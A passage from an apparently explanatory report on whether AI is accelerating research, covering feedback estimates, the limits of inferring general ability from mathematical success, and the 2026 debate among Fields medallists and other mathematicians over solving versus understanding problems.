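| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, the reported 9 per cent is already above the threshold. But research effort may have recently grown much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion that feedback is still too weak is therefore plausible but far from certain.

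The same paper's figures allow a second check. Older estimates imply that one more capability point is worth about as much as 15 to 30 per cent more copies. If companies divide their budgets efficiently, the effect of AI labour on research effort is proportional to its share of spending. A 15 per cent gain per point would require companies to spend at least half, and perhaps all, of their research budgets on running AI researchers. They don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

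So the 9 per cent figure does not contradict an r above 1. Feedback could be too weak while people and experiments still make up most of research, then become strong enough as AI takes over more of it. There are signs of such a change. Anthropic compared its researchers' choices about what to do next with those made by AI. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

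### Whether success in mathematics transfers

The AI industry has invested heavily in the idea that proving theorems is a step towards general reasoning, according to Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. In the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, more than 150 professors objected that companies "misleadingly use specific mathematical tasks as metrics for the general reasoning capacities" of their products, as quoted in Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026).

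Past experience supports some caution about inferring general ability from success in mathematics. In about 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson expected the medal to be one more benchmark. In their 2026 interview, *Grant Sanderson*, Patel says that this answer proved correct. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, and people still do many jobs that AI can't.

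Mathematics has the advantage that a program such as Lean can check a proof quickly. AI developers can use these checks to train a model on millions of attempts, and researchers can discard the failures without reading them. Checking takes much longer when nobody has written the proof in a form that such a program can read. Scientific American reports that journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

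In other sciences, a correct idea can look worse than its rival for decades. Patel, in *Terence Tao*, gives the example of Copernicus, who placed the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits. He assumed the orbits were circular, so his model predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's, which had the Earth at the centre. An AI system trained to prefer whichever theory predicted best would have rejected the Sun-centred model, even though it was closer to the truth. Kepler later replaced the circles with ellipses, which took years of work and much better observations.

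Research on AI itself lies between these cases. It is easy to measure whether a program runs faster, but harder to judge whether a new design will still work in a much larger model. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in tasks that are easy to check. Mathematics and software could then advance very quickly while progress in less orderly fields remained slow.

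Even in mathematics, the recent pace may not last, because AI systems started with a large backlog of open problems. Suppose there are 4,000 open problems, mathematicians add 80 a year, and a new system can solve one in ten. It would solve 400 from the backlog in its first year and then 8 a year, a fall of 98 per cent with no change in its ability. A more capable model would solve more of the backlog, but the pace would stay high only if better models kept arriving or someone posed suitable problems much faster.

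The backlog may also contain results that require only combining existing ideas. Patel and Tao discuss such a "deductive overhang", and Patel asked Sanderson how much AI could find by systematically connecting ideas in the literature. Nobody knows how many of these results exist. If there are very many, AI could make discoveries rapidly for years without new concepts, and the record of those years would look like a permanent acceleration.

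The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers's observation that almost all the most celebrated AI results had been counterexamples. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, and it may come from a clever search rather than a new theory. But Gowers also said that AI could find difficult proofs, and the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if it stands, is a much larger one than any available to him at the time.

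Researchers may start to choose problems because AI can solve them. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that universities and funders may reward such work for its own sake. An article in UC San Diego Today says that automated methods could draw attention away from more valuable questions. The number of solved problems would then grow faster than the value of the solutions, much as the number of papers may have grown faster than knowledge.

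### Solving problems and understanding them

Some mathematicians deny that the number of solved problems measures progress. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston wrote that mathematicians succeed if they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He said they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

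In the 1970s Thurston proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, much faster than other mathematicians could absorb them. Within a few years others were leaving the subject, and some advised students to avoid it because they thought he was solving all the open problems. Thurston thought that plenty of interesting questions remained, but that outsiders had found his papers hard to learn from. When he turned to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into explaining his ideas, and many people joined him.

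The Fields medallists' declaration of 2026 applies a similar view to AI. Tao (2026) published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September, on behalf of himself and 24 other medallists. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground for new ideas. When people solved a famous problem, others usually spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until students could learn it from a textbook. Companies that rush to announce solutions leave out this work and often fail to credit earlier research. More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

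Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians have always differed in what they want. Some seek understanding in order to solve problems and others do the reverse, and he does not want to call either attitude wrong. He also gives an example that supports the medallists. At about 11 he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but in the attempt he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, and he later understood that topic better for having found the pattern himself.

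Other critics doubt that understanding will remain a human speciality. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already use theorems they do not fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He thinks people can build on machine proofs in the same way once a computer has verified them.

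In the second reply, Levent Doğan of LMU Munich asks why AI should become very good at proving theorems without improving at the rest of mathematics. A system that can prove a theorem might also learn to explain it, simplify it and ask what to prove next. Doğan adds that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for how many papers they publish, so it is odd to blame machines for producing many.

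Forecasts of discovery depend on whether later research needs people to understand earlier results. Knowing only that a statement is true gives later researchers little to build on, whereas a new method may help with many other problems. If people continue to choose the problems and develop the methods, progress can't get far ahead of what they understand. If AI systems can learn methods from one another's proofs, that limit is much weaker.

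There is a little evidence that machines can build on unconfirmed results, since one of OpenAI's October papers relied on two others from the same release that are still unconfirmed. People can also come to understand a machine proof after it has been produced, as some mathematicians have begun to do with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

In *The End of Mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt (2026) tells a story in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and yet mathematical progress stalls, because universities and journals fail to adapt. He does not present this as a prediction. A month later, in *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) argued that people could understand more mathematics even as its production depended less on them. AI systems could go on solving many problems in both cases, so counting their solutions would not show which was happening.
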